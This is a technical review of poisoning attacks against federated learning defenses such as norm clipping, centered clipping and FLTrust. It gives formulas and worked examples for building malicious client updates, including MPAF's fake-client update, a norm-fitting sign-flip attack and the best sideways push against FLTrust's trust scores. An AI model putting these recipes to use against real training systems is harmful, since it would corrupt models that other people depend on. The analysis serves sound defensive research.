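The low figures for plain averaging deserve more suspicion, because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure the damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. If a malicious client wrecks the model in round 400, this measure still counts its accuracy in round 399. A server could recover that earlier model only if it kept old copies and had test data to tell which was best. The choice of measure matters less for clipping, because a clipped update cannot ruin the model in one round.

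They also tested whether slow poisoning adds up by running 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, which both take more computation. Multi-Krum repeats Krum's selection and averages the chosen updates. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging.

Even so, Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect production systems from untargeted attacks, and they question the need for more elaborate rules. Part of their argument is that clipping needs about as much computation as averaging, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients. The elaborate rules also did no better against a strong attacker. With 10% of all clients malicious, all the defenses lost accuracy,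 and clipping did about as well as trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and better on FEMNIST. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested at most 10% malicious clients, whereas the studies they criticize assume 20% to 50%.

### Is 0.01% the right number?

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion assumes that the attacker must take over real phones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) argues that an attacker can instead create fake clients with free Android emulators, several of which can run on one machine. The attacker fully controls an emulated phone and does not need to evade a real owner's anti-malware software.

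Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated part of this. They assume that production systems keep out fake accounts, and argue that a provider facing millions of them should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning. So the two groups disagree mainly about how well a server can verify that a client is a real phone. Cao and Gong simulate their fake clients and do not try to register emulators with a protected service. Feasibility also depends on the size of the service. Reaching 10% would take 100 million emulated phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations, but 1,000 for an app with 10,000 users, which sounds much more feasible.

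Cao and Gong's second objection applies even without fake clients. They argue that a security claim should cover the worst case, and that a single compromised phone can badly damage a plain average if the server happens to select it near the end of training. This objection is much stronger against plain averaging than against clipping.

The argument from cost also doesn't cover small federations. For banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical because the participants have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. They therefore tested only data poisoning in this setting and found it had no effect even on plain averaging. That test gives no evidence about how well clipping would protect a consortium from a dishonest member or a hacked hospital.

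### Dragging the model toward a bad one

A fake client has no real training data, so its owner cannot run projected gradient ascent. MPAF needs only the global model that the server sends out. The attacker picks a base model $G'$ with the same architecture and poor accuracy, for instance one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

$$u = \lambda\,(G' - G),$$

with $\lambda$ set to one million in the experiments.

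MPAF's target never changes, so the fake clients' updates from different rounds add up. Cao and Gong suspect that attacks which solve a new problem each round partly cancel themselves out, and their tests on Purchase support this. Against trimmed mean, with 1,000 genuine and 100 fake clients, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32%, while sending random noise or reversing the previous global change lowered it by at most 4%. Sampling between 1% and 100% of the clients per round made little difference, because the fake clients' expected share of each round stays the same.

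Clipping cancels the scaling factor $\lambda$ but not the direction of the fake updates. Cao and Gong tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes, again with 100 fake clients (9.1% of the total) and 1,000 genuine ones. Every client took part in every round. The server, which knew the number of fake clients, clipped the updates and then applied trimmed mean. Without an attack or clipping, the model reached 85% accuracy. Under MPAF, the highest accuracy at any norm limit was 68%, with a limit of around 100. Tighter limits narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mostly because the unattacked model got worse.

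The test doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of trimmed mean. Cao and Gong leave out plain averaging because, they write, its accuracy under MPAF stayed close to random guessing. If that includes averaging after clipping, the low-overhead defense that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend gave almost no protection against this many fake clients.

### Centered clipping as published and as attacked

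Ordinary clipping measures length from zero. Centered clipping measures it from a reference point $v$, which the server takes from the previous round's aggregate. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced the rule, with a limit $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|u_i - v\|}\Big).$$

The server can repeat this step several times in a round, each time starting from the latest $v$. The paper combines the rule with momentum. Clients send a running average of their recent updates, which reduces random variation.

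Suppose the previous aggregate was $(3, 4)$, an honest client sends $(3.6, 4.8)$ and a malicious one sends $(-3, -4)$. With $\tau = 1$, the honest update passes unchanged because it lies 1 from the previous aggregate. The malicious update lies 10 away, so the server clips it to $(2.4, 3.2)$, which points in the same direction as the honest update. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 1 would shrink the two updates to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, which cancel. A limit of 6 would leave the honest update unchanged, but it would also leave the malicious one unchanged.

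Yang and colleagues attack centered clipping, but the rule they describe is simpler than the published one. The server multiplies each $u_i$ by $\min(1, \tau/\|u_i\|)$ and averages the results. This is ordinary norm clipping, which is the published rule with $v = 0$ and a single step. Their results are therefore good evidence about norm clipping but weaker evidence about clipping around the previous aggregate. A malicious client could probably estimate $v$ from consecutive global models and place its update at a distance $\tau$ from it, but they don't test that attack.

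Even the scale of $\tau$ is uncertain. In the pseudocode for the same rule in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Poisoning Defenses to Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the server adds up the clipped updates without dividing by their number. With 50 clients, this makes every step 50 times longer than averaging would, so $\tau = 10$ in these experiments cannot be compared directly with $\tau = 10$ elsewhere.

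### Searching for the largest update that fits

The attack starts from one honest update $g$, which the attacker can compute from its own clean data. It takes the sign of every parameter's entry (plus or minus one), reverses all the signs, and adds a multiple $\gamma$ of the result:

$$u = g - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{with the largest } \gamma \text{ such that } \|u\| \le \tau .$$

The attacker finds $\gamma$ by trial. If the update fits within the limit, it raises $\gamma$, and if not, it lowers $\gamma$, halving the change each time. The condition is a quadratic in $\gamma$, so a formula also works. Writing $\|g\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute entries of $g$ and $d$ for the number of parameters,

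$$\gamma = \frac{\|g\|_1 + \sqrt{\|g\|_1^2 + d\,(\tau^2 - \|g\|^2)}}{d}.$$

For $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $\tau = 5$, this gives $\gamma \approx 3.89$ and $u \approx (-3.59, 3.49)$, which has norm 5 and opposes the honest update in both parameters. The sign vector changes every parameter by the same amount, including those that the honest update barely changes.

Fang and colleagues had used the same construction, but their search starts from a large $\gamma$ and only halves it, so it can stop well short of the limit. Yang and colleagues compared these two attacks and a third, Little Is Enough, which doesn't use the limit. It shifts each parameter of the average honest update by a small multiple of that parameter's standard deviation across clients.

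All 50 clients took part in each of the 200 rounds, so the fraction of malicious clients was the same in every round as among all clients. The data was IID for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and non-IID for FEMNIST. On FEMNIST, the server also used bucketing, averaging the updates in small random groups before clipping. The clipping limit was 10.

| Main-task accuracy at $\tau = 10$ (%) | Malicious | Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, honest updates known | Yang and colleagues, own clean data only |
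|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (84 without attack) | 2% | 84 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| | 5% | 84 | 76 | 72 | 69 |
| | 10% | 84 | 65 | 58 | 62 |
| | 20% | 84 | 49 | 40 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 (66 without attack) | 2% | 66 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | 5% | 60 | 66 | 45 | 48 |
| | 10% | 49 | 65 | 11 | 14 |
| | 20% | 43 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| FEMNIST (92 without attack) | 2% | 92 | 89 | 83 | 87 |
| | 5% | 89 | 80 | 10 | 9 |
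| | 10% | 79 | 65 | 9 | 12 |
| | 20% | 57 | 32 | 9 | 13 |

With five malicious clients among 50, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 66% to 11%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Fang and colleagues' attack left it at 65%, so testing only that attack would have made this limit look safe. Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker very little. On FEMNIST, accuracy under attack stayed between 3% and 15% regardless of the number of buckets.

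The attacker doesn't need to know $\tau$ either. Yang and colleagues also let it guess a value between 0.1 and 1,000 and fit its update to that guess. Low guesses left most of the allowed norm unused. With a guess of 1 against a true limit of 10, the CIFAR-10 model kept 64% accuracy with 10% malicious clients. High guesses worked well because the server shortens long updates instead of rejecting them.

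Some of the results for high guesses are hard to explain, though. With a single malicious client on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64% when the attacker correctly guessed the limit of 10, but 10% when it guessed 100. The server should shorten the longer update to 10, so the two updates should differ only in direction. The direction does change somewhat, because clipping also shrinks the honest component $g$, but that seems a small cause for such a large drop.

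### What the results imply for the limit

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of $\tau$. The table shows the runs in which 10% of clients are malicious and the attacker knows the honest updates. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, then with an attacker who matches the limit, then with one who aims for a length of 1,000.

| Limit $\tau$ | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | FEMNIST with bucketing (%) |
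|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 / 80 / 78 | 12 / 10 / 8 | 87 / 84 / 78 |
| 1 | 84 / 79 / 79 | 40 / 38 / 12 | 94 / 87 / 44 |
| 10 | 84 / 58 / 65 | 66 / 11 / 9 | 92 / 9 / 9 |
| 100 | 85 / 0 / 0 | 64 / 10 / 7 | 92 / 12 / 10 |

(An accuracy of 0% on ten classes is worse than guessing and probably reflects a numerical breakdown in training.)

On Fashion-MNIST, clipping limits of 0.1 and 1 both kept accuracy near 80% under attack, and a limit of 1 did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. None of the limits worked well on CIFAR-10. At 0.1 the model did not learn even without an attacker, at 1 it lost 26 points of accuracy before any attack and could still collapse under one, and at 10 it learned well but had no protection. A limit tuned on Fashion-MNIST would therefore have failed on CIFAR-10.

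*Learning from History*, by contrast, found centered clipping "very stable" across limits $\tau$ of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, with one, three or five steps per round and no momentum. Centered clipping measures length from the previous aggregate, so $\tau$ limits only how much the aggregate can change in a step, and the aggregate can still grow over many rounds. This may explain the good result at 0.1, since a server that measured length from zero could never produce an aggregate longer than $\tau$, and a tiny limit would make the model learn very slowly. The good result at 1,000 is less reassuring because a limit that high should rarely clip anything, so the attacks in that test probably didn't rely on long updates.

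The inequality from the backdoor case helps explain why the useful range is so narrow. For a malicious fraction $\delta$ of the clients in a round, the attacker gains ground when

$$\frac{M}{r} > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is 9,999 at a malicious fraction of 0.01%, 99 at 1%, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. A phone deployment of the kind Shejwalkar and colleagues describe can therefore get the limit badly wrong and still be safe, but a consortium with one dishonest member in ten cannot. Yang and colleagues increased $\tau$ tenfold at a time, a larger step than the ninefold leeway at 10%, so a limit between 1 and 10 might have worked better on CIFAR-10 than any they tried.

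Lowering the limit $M$ stops helping once $M$ is below the typical length of honest updates. The server then shortens those updates too, so $r$ falls in proportion to $M$, the ratio stops improving, and training only gets slower. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering $M$ from 1 to 0.1 did not help under attack, as expected, although it still helped on FEMNIST.

This favors a limit close to the typical honest norm, recomputed as training proceeds, like the median-based limit that Lycklama and colleagues used against backdoors. Yang and colleagues ran backdoor attacks against FLAME, a defense that combines a median-based limit with clustering, but neither they nor Cao and Gong tested such a limit against an attack on main-task accuracy. Even a limit set at the honest norm would not remove the threat entirely, because $M/r$ would then depend on how well honest updates agree. At 10% malicious clients, the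 attacker still wins if the honest updates' average component along their common direction is less than about a ninth of their length.

Momentum and more data per client should both improve that agreement. On CIFAR-10 with clipping and 1% of all clients malicious, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that projected gradient ascent did less damage when honest clients held an average of 50 images instead of 10.

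## FLTrust and the adaptive attack its authors ran

FLTrust, a defense based on trust scores, limits both the direction and the length of client updates. Cao and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack, and accuracy barely fell even when about half of the clients were malicious. Much of that protection comes from the limits on direction and length. The attack's search was weak, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

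### How the server scores and combines updates

Before training begins, the server collects its root dataset, by default 100 examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The server trains the current global model on the root dataset, exactly as a client would on its own data. The result is the server update $g_0$.
2. For each client update $u_i$, the server computes the cosine similarity $c_i = \cos(u_i, g_0)$. The client's trust score is $\max(0, c_i)$.
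3. The server rescales every client update to the norm of $g_0$, shortening long updates and lengthening short ones.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights, and adds the result, times a learning rate $\alpha$, to the global model.

In one formula, the aggregate is

$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)} .$$

Suppose the server update is $(3, 4)$, which has norm 5. One honest client sends $(8, 6)$, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the server update and becomes $(4, 3)$ after rescaling. Another sends $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.8 and becomes $(0, 5)$. A malicious client sends $(-30, -40)$, which points in the opposite direction to the server update and is ten times as long, so it gets a score of zero and no weight in the average. The aggregate is the average of $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$ with weights 0.96 and 0.8, about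 $(2.2, 3.9)$.

The server update sets the trust scores and the length to which client updates are scaled, but it is not part of the average. If no client has a positive score, the formula divides by zero. An implementation by Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, applies the server update in that case.

Two limits on the aggregate follow directly. All the rescaled updates have norm $\|g_0\|$, and an average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than they are, so $\|g\| \le \|g_0\|$. The component of the aggregate along the server update, as a fraction of the server update's norm, is

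$$\frac{\langle g, g_0\rangle}{\|g_0\|^2} = \frac{\sum_{c_i>0} c_i^2}{\sum_{c_i>0} c_i} > 0 ,$$

so the aggregate never points against the server update, whatever the malicious clients send and however many of them there are.

### What a malicious client can still do

The attacker can still push sideways. Let each of $m$ malicious clients send the same update, with cosine $c$ to the server update and everything else in one perpendicular direction of the attacker's choice. Write $H$ for the sum of the honest clients' trust scores. The malicious clients then hold a share $mc/(mc+H)$ of the total weight, and they move the aggregate sideways by

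$$P(c) = \frac{mc}{mc+H}\,\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

measured in units of $\|g_0\|$. A higher cosine buys more weight and leaves less of the update for the sideways part. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, the solution of $c^3 + 2hc^2 = h$ with $h = H/m$.

If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and every honest update has a cosine of 0.3 with the server update, then $H = 24$ and $h = 1.2$. The best $c$ is about 0.63, which gives the malicious 20% of clients 34% of the weight. The sideways push is 0.27 times the server update's norm. The table varies the two assumptions.

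| Malicious clients of 100 | Cosine of honest updates with server update | Best malicious cosine | Malicious share of weight | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 29% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 34% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 58% | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 55% | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 70% | 0.62 |

The best malicious update therefore agrees with the server update more closely than an honest one does, and FLTrust gives it a higher trust score. Clipping updates to the same norm would limit 20 malicious clients to a push of 0.2, which is less than FLTrust allows perpendicular to the server update, but would let them push in any direction, including directly opposite the server update.

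This calculation favors the attacker in one way, by assuming that the attacker knows the direction of the server update. It also assumes that all honest updates have the same cosine with the server update, that their components perpendicular to the server update cancel out, and that the server uses every client in every round. The cosine of 0.3 is a guess, though measured values are not far from it. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained the last layer of an image classifier (12,810 parameters) on sketches spread unevenly over ten clients. With a root dataset of 1,000 images, honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43. Training a full network with a smaller root dataset would probably give lower scores, which help the attacker, because both the client and server updates would be noisier.

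A sideways push need not do any harm. Moving the model perpendicular to the server update does not, to a first approximation, change its loss on the root dataset. In the example with 20 malicious clients, the aggregate's component along the server update even rises from 0.3 to 0.41. The push can hurt if the server update points away from the direction that would improve the model on the clients' data. Let $k$ be the cosine between the server update and that better direction. An attacker who leans to the opposite side of the server update sends something that works against the clients' data whenever

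$$c^2 + k^2 < 1 .$$

At a malicious cosine of 0.63, that means $k$ below about 0.78. Suppose $k$ is 0.6 and honest updates have a cosine of 0.5 with the better direction, which gives them an average cosine of 0.3 with the server update. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, progress along the better direction falls from 0.5 to about 0.24 of the server update's norm, so training slows to about half speed but the model still improves. With more malicious clients or a worse server update, progress can become negative.

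### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a proof that FLTrust limits the damage from "an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes a loss that is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ (it curves upward at least that much in every direction) and whose gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. It also assumes that clients and server draw their data from the same distribution, and that each client takes one gradient step per round. With $w^t$ for the global model after $t$ rounds and $w^*$ for the best possible model, the theorem states that with high probability

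$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0-w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

$$\rho = 1 - \Big(\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\Big).$$

$\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the sampling error of the root dataset and shrink as it grows. The bound is useful only if the quantity in brackets is below 1, so that the first term decays to zero.

The bracket is always greater than 1. The proof in the paper's appendix obtains the square root by setting the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term in the bracket $2\alpha L = \mu/L$. Call this ratio $x$. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $\sqrt{1-x^2/4} \ge 1-x^2/4$, so the bracket is at least $1 + x - x^2/4$, which exceeds 1. At $x = 0.1$ it is about 1.1 even with a perfect root dataset, and the bound grows by about 10% a round. Changing the learning rate doesn't help. For a general $\alpha$, the square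 root in the proof is $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2L^2-\alpha\mu}$, and since $\mu \le L$, the bracket is still at least $1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\alpha L$ for any rate small enough to be useful.

The proof bounds the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient by twice the gradient's length plus sampling error, which is too loose. An error that large would allow the aggregate to point backwards, which the rule prevents. A tighter proof could use that fact, but the claim would still be false for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, whose minimum is at the origin, and the global model is at $(4, 0)$, where a perfect server update is $(-4, 0)$. If every client is malicious and sends an update very close to $(0, 4)$, tilted just enough to earn a positive score, then the proof's learning rate of $\tfrac12$ takes the model to about $(4, 2)$. Its distance from the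 minimum grows from 4 to about 4.47, and the attacker can repeat this every round.

### The adaptive attack

For their attack, Cao and colleagues took the general framework of Fang and colleagues and put the FLTrust rule into it. Let $g$ be the aggregate without an attack, $g'$ the aggregate with one, and $s$ the vector of signs of $g$. The attacker looks for malicious updates that maximize

$$s^{T}(g - g'),$$

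which is large when the attack moves many parameters against the direction they would otherwise have taken. Since FLTrust discards the length of every update, the attacker needs to optimize only unit vectors $e'_1, \dots, e'_m$. It knows everything: the server update, all honest updates and the rule.

1. The starting point for each $e'_i$ is the Trim attack, which Fang and colleagues designed against trimmed mean and the median. For a parameter that honest clients would raise on average, the malicious clients send a value at or below the lowest honest one, and for a parameter that honest clients would lower, a value at or above the highest.
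2. The attacker draws a random direction $u$ from a Gaussian distribution, moves $e'_i$ a little along it and measures how much the objective $h$ changes. This gives the estimate
$$\nabla h \approx \frac{h(e'_i+\gamma u)-h(e'_i)}{\gamma}\,u .$$
3. It takes a small step along the estimate and rescales $e'_i$ to length 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times for one client, moves on to the next, and goes through all the malicious clients ten times.

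The tests used six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and all clients taking part in every round. There were 100 clients, except for HAR (activity recognition from phone sensors, with 30 people as the clients) and CH-MNIST (images of colorectal tissue, with 40 clients). The root dataset had 100 examples drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples. The table gives the test error (100% minus main-task accuracy).

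| Test error (%) | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, worst untargeted attack tested | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, Trim attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 4 | 28 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 10 | 90 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 16 | 90 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| HAR | 3 | 32 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| CH-MNIST, non-IID | 10 | 64 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

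On CIFAR-10 the adaptive attack raised FLTrust's error from 18% to 20%, while plain averaging's had reached 90%. Without an attack, FLTrust's error was two points higher than plain averaging's. Cao and colleagues also raised the fraction of malicious clients under the adaptive attack. They report that FLTrust's error stayed close to that of unattacked plain averaging with over 60% of clients malicious on IID MNIST, up to 60% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, over 40% on non-IID MNIST and CH-MNIST, and up to 40% on HAR. Elsewhere the paper puts the limit for non-IID MNIST at 90%. Trimmed mean cannot run when more than 50% of clients are malicious.

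The backdoor test in the FLTrust paper was not adaptive. Malicious clients added trigger images to their data and multiplied their updates by the number of clients, as in model replacement. FLTrust's rescaling undoes that multiplication, and backdoor accuracy stayed at or below 3% on every dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a backdoor without any scaling. With three of ten clients malicious, backdoor accuracy after 50 rounds was 21.9% under plain averaging and 1.8% under FLTrust. With five malicious clients, it was 31.3% and 4.0%. Under FLTrust it had been 3.0% ten rounds earlier, so the defense was slowing the backdoor but had not stopped it. Every client in their experiment had a positive trust score in every round, and the malicious ones averaged 0.16 to 0.29, much lower than an adaptive attacker would have aimed for.

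### How hard the attack searched

On all six datasets, FLTrust's reported error is identical under the adaptive attack and the Trim attack. The adaptive attack starts from the Trim attack, so its optimization did not measurably increase the error. Perhaps FLTrust leaves no room for a stronger attack, but the details of the search suggest that it hardly moved from its starting point.

The attack tries 100 random directions per malicious client in each round. The network for the digit datasets has at least about 140,000 parameters, so 100 random directions capture about 0.07% of a gradient's squared length. The combined step therefore has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with the direction the attacker wants.

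The search's starting point may be a bigger problem than its step. It starts from the Trim attack, which sends a value opposing the average of the honest updates when they disagree about a parameter's sign. The malicious update therefore probably has a negative cosine with the server update, and so a trust score of zero. A client with a score of zero has no influence on the aggregate, so small changes to its update leave the objective unchanged and the estimated gradient is zero. With the paper's settings, a random probe typically changes the cosine by 0.0035, so a search that starts at a cosine of $-0.05$ would almost never reach a positive one. The paper doesn't report the malicious clients' trust scores, which would settle the matter. An attacker could avoid the problem by starting from a clean update and rotating it toward a perpendicular direction.

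Against the other aggregation rules, the adaptive attack and the Trim attack give different results. On HAR, for example, the Trim attack raises the error of plain averaging to 32%, while the adaptive attack raises it only to 4%. But the adaptive attack also rescales its updates to the norm of the server update, and that alone could explain the difference.

The adaptive attack also appears weak in a test on IID MNIST with a skewed root dataset, in which 60% of the root examples belonged to one class. It raised FLTrust's error to 12%, while the Krum attack of Fang and colleagues, which they designed for a different rule, raised it to 89%. An attack that came close to maximizing the damage to FLTrust should not do far less damage than one designed without FLTrust in mind.

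The attack's objective measures how far parameters move against their usual direction, not how much the loss rises. The attack also optimizes each round separately, so its changes from different rounds can cancel out. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. Researchers have since built attacks around the cosine score, such as Faker in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023). An attacker can also concentrate the part of its update perpendicular to the server's in a few layers of the model.

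Independent tests support FLTrust against attacks not designed for it. Mouri and colleagues ran seven attacks on the Purchase data with 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server sampled 1% of all clients each round. Accuracy under FLTrust was 74% without an attack and fell by 3 to 7 percentage points with one. Under plain averaging, three of the same attacks each lowered accuracy by more than 70 points. Their own strongest attack, as their supplement describes it, subtracts a multiple of a clean update from that update. The result points either in the same direction as the clean update or in the opposite direction, so FLTrust either treats it as honest or is likely to drop it.

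### Which parts of the rule matter

Cao and colleagues removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time and repeated the attacks on non-IID MNIST. The backdoor column gives test error, with backdoor accuracy in parentheses.

| Variant, test error (%) | No attack | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5 | 6 | 5 (0) | 6 |
| Train on the root dataset alone | 21 | – | – | – |
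| Keep negative cosines as weights | 28 | 90 | 94 (8) | 90 |
| No rescaling | 5 | 8 | 94 (8) | 6 |
| Shorten long updates, leave short ones | 6 | 6 | 6 (1) | 6 |
| Average in the server update with a score of 1 | 7 | 10 | 8 (1) | 94 |

Training on the 100 root examples alone gives 21% error, so the clients contribute a great deal even when a fifth of them are malicious.

Keeping negative cosines lets malicious clients reverse or inflate the aggregate, because the weights in the formula's denominator can then add up to a negative number or a small positive one. The numerator does no harm, since a negative weight times a backward update points forward. If 70 honest clients have a cosine of 0.3 and 30 malicious ones have a cosine of $-1$, the weights add up to $21 - 30 = -9$. Dividing by this negative number reverses the aggregate, which then points backwards along the server update at about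 four times its length. Even with 20 malicious clients and 80 honest ones, the weights add up to only 4, and the forward step is nearly seven times too long.

Without rescaling, a client with a positive score can send an update of any length, and the scaled backdoor attack ruins the model. Lengthening short updates changes the results by at most one point.

The 94% error under the adaptive attack in the last row is hard to explain, because counting the server's own update as one more client, with a score of 1, should pull the aggregate toward that update and shrink the attacker's share of the weight. Cao and colleagues suggest that the root dataset is too small and may differ from the clients' data. That could explain the slightly higher error under the other attacks, but not the 94%, since training on the root dataset alone gives an error of 21%.

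### When the root dataset does not match the clients' data

In the tests above, the root dataset was a random sample of the clients' data. Cao and colleagues then skewed it by drawing a fixed share of its 100 examples, called the bias, from a single class. With ten classes, a bias of 0.1 means no skew. Each cell gives FLTrust's test error without an attack and under the adaptive attack.

| Test error (%), no attack / adaptive attack | No skew | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
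|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 90 | 34 / 90 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 11 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 15 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 27 | 21 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| HAR | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 7 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
| CH-MNIST | 10 / 13 | 11 / 14 | 13 / 89 | 13 / 89 | 89 / 89 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate skew. At a bias of 0.4, the adaptive attack adds at most nine percentage points of error on any dataset. At 0.6, the defense fails on three of the six datasets, and the error on CIFAR-10 under attack is 68%. At 0.8, the CIFAR-10 error is 90% even without an attacker.

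Intermediate skew in the root dataset is dangerous because it raises the error only slightly until somebody attacks. On Fashion-MNIST at a bias of 0.6, the error without an attack is 15%, four points above normal, which an operator might attribute to ordinary variation. Under attack it is 90%. The condition $c^2 + k^2 < 1$ plausibly explains this. A skewed root dataset lowers $k$, the agreement between the server update and the direction that would help on the clients' data, so malicious updates can score well while opposing that direction. Honest clients whose data differs most from the root dataset also lose weight, which raises the attacker's share.

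Here the adaptive attack also does much more damage than the Trim attack. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.6, FLTrust's error is 21% under the Trim attack and 90% under the adaptive attack. On non-IID MNIST at 0.8, the errors are 16% and 90%. The adaptive attack's optimizer can evidently make progress in these conditions, perhaps because its starting point already has a positive score against a skewed reference.

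How much this matters depends on where a server gets its root dataset. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type on Gboard to create such data for its next-word prediction. Employees of one company probably don't write like the keyboard's users as a whole. This difference is subtler than having 60% of examples from one class, and the experiments don't show how much of it FLTrust can tolerate. A larger sample reduces only noise, because more examples from the wrong population would leave $k$ unchanged. Even with representative examples, going from 100 to 500 lowered the error on non-IID MNIST only slightly. The root dataset must also be free of poison, and Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with it.

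*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) objects to the trust score from the honest clients' side. It argues that cutting the score at zero can discard updates that differ from the reference only because the client's data is unusual. Its own method, BR-DRAG, keeps every update but bends it toward the server's reference. With $r$ for the reference, $u$ for a client update rescaled to the norm of $r$, and a constant $a$ between 0 and 1, the server uses

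$$v = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\, r, \qquad \lambda = a\,(1-\cos(u,r)).$$

With $a = \tfrac12$, the server replaces an exactly opposite update with the reference and leaves an aligned one unchanged. This keeps more information from unusual honest clients than FLTrust does. Perifanis and Pavlidis saw no client's update discarded entirely, though their clients all started from a model that was already 97.5% accurate. Pulling updates toward the reference also gives the root dataset more influence, so a skewed root dataset should do more damage. BR-DRAG's default root dataset has 3,000 examples, thirty times as many as FLTrust's.

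## Later attacks on cosine similarity scores

Cao and colleagues' adaptive attack did no more damage than the generic attack it started from, so it left open whether a better search would defeat FLTrust. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Zhilin Wang, Qin Hu and Xukai Zou claimed a much stronger attack, Faker, and reported that it ruined models protected by FLTrust and other similarity-scoring defenses. But they describe the attack on clients' whole models, while FLTrust scores updates, so their result is weak evidence against FLTrust.

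### Different vectors with the same score

Suppose the server's reference is $(2, 2, 2)$, an honest client sends $(4, 1, 1)$ and an attacker sends $(1, 1, 4)$. Both clients' vectors have a norm of 4.24, lie 2.45 from the reference and have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with it. A server that uses only these three numbers cannot tell the two vectors apart, even though the cosine similarity between them is 0.5. With three parameters, all the vectors with this norm and cosine form a circle around the reference. With a million parameters, they form a sphere with almost a million dimensions.

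If two vectors each have a cosine of $c$ with the reference, the cosine between them can be as low as $2c^2-1$. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a cosine of about $0.4$ for honest clients. At that value the minimum is $-0.68$, so two updates can receive the same trust score and point about 133° apart. Wang, Hu and Zou call this the "curse" of similarity.

The geometry is correct, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do much harm. Under FLTrust's rule, the attacker can still only push sideways, by an amount that depends on how many clients it controls.

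### How Faker chooses its multipliers

A malicious client first trains honestly and obtains a local model $w$. It doesn't know the server's reference, so it uses $w$ instead. It then multiplies each parameter $w_j$ by a separate positive number $\alpha_j$ and sends the result. It picks the multipliers to maximize the product of the amount of change and the poisoned model's similarity to $w$, while keeping that similarity within the range the defense accepts.

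The natural measure of change is $\sum_j |w_j|\,|\alpha_j-1|$, but Wang, Hu and Zou replace it with $\sum_j \alpha_j$ to simplify the computation. Doubling a parameter that is nearly zero then counts as much as doubling the largest one.

For FLTrust, the attacker maximizes

$$f(\alpha) = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j^2\alpha_j\big)\big(\sum_j \alpha_j\big)}{\sum_j w_j^2\alpha_j^2}$$

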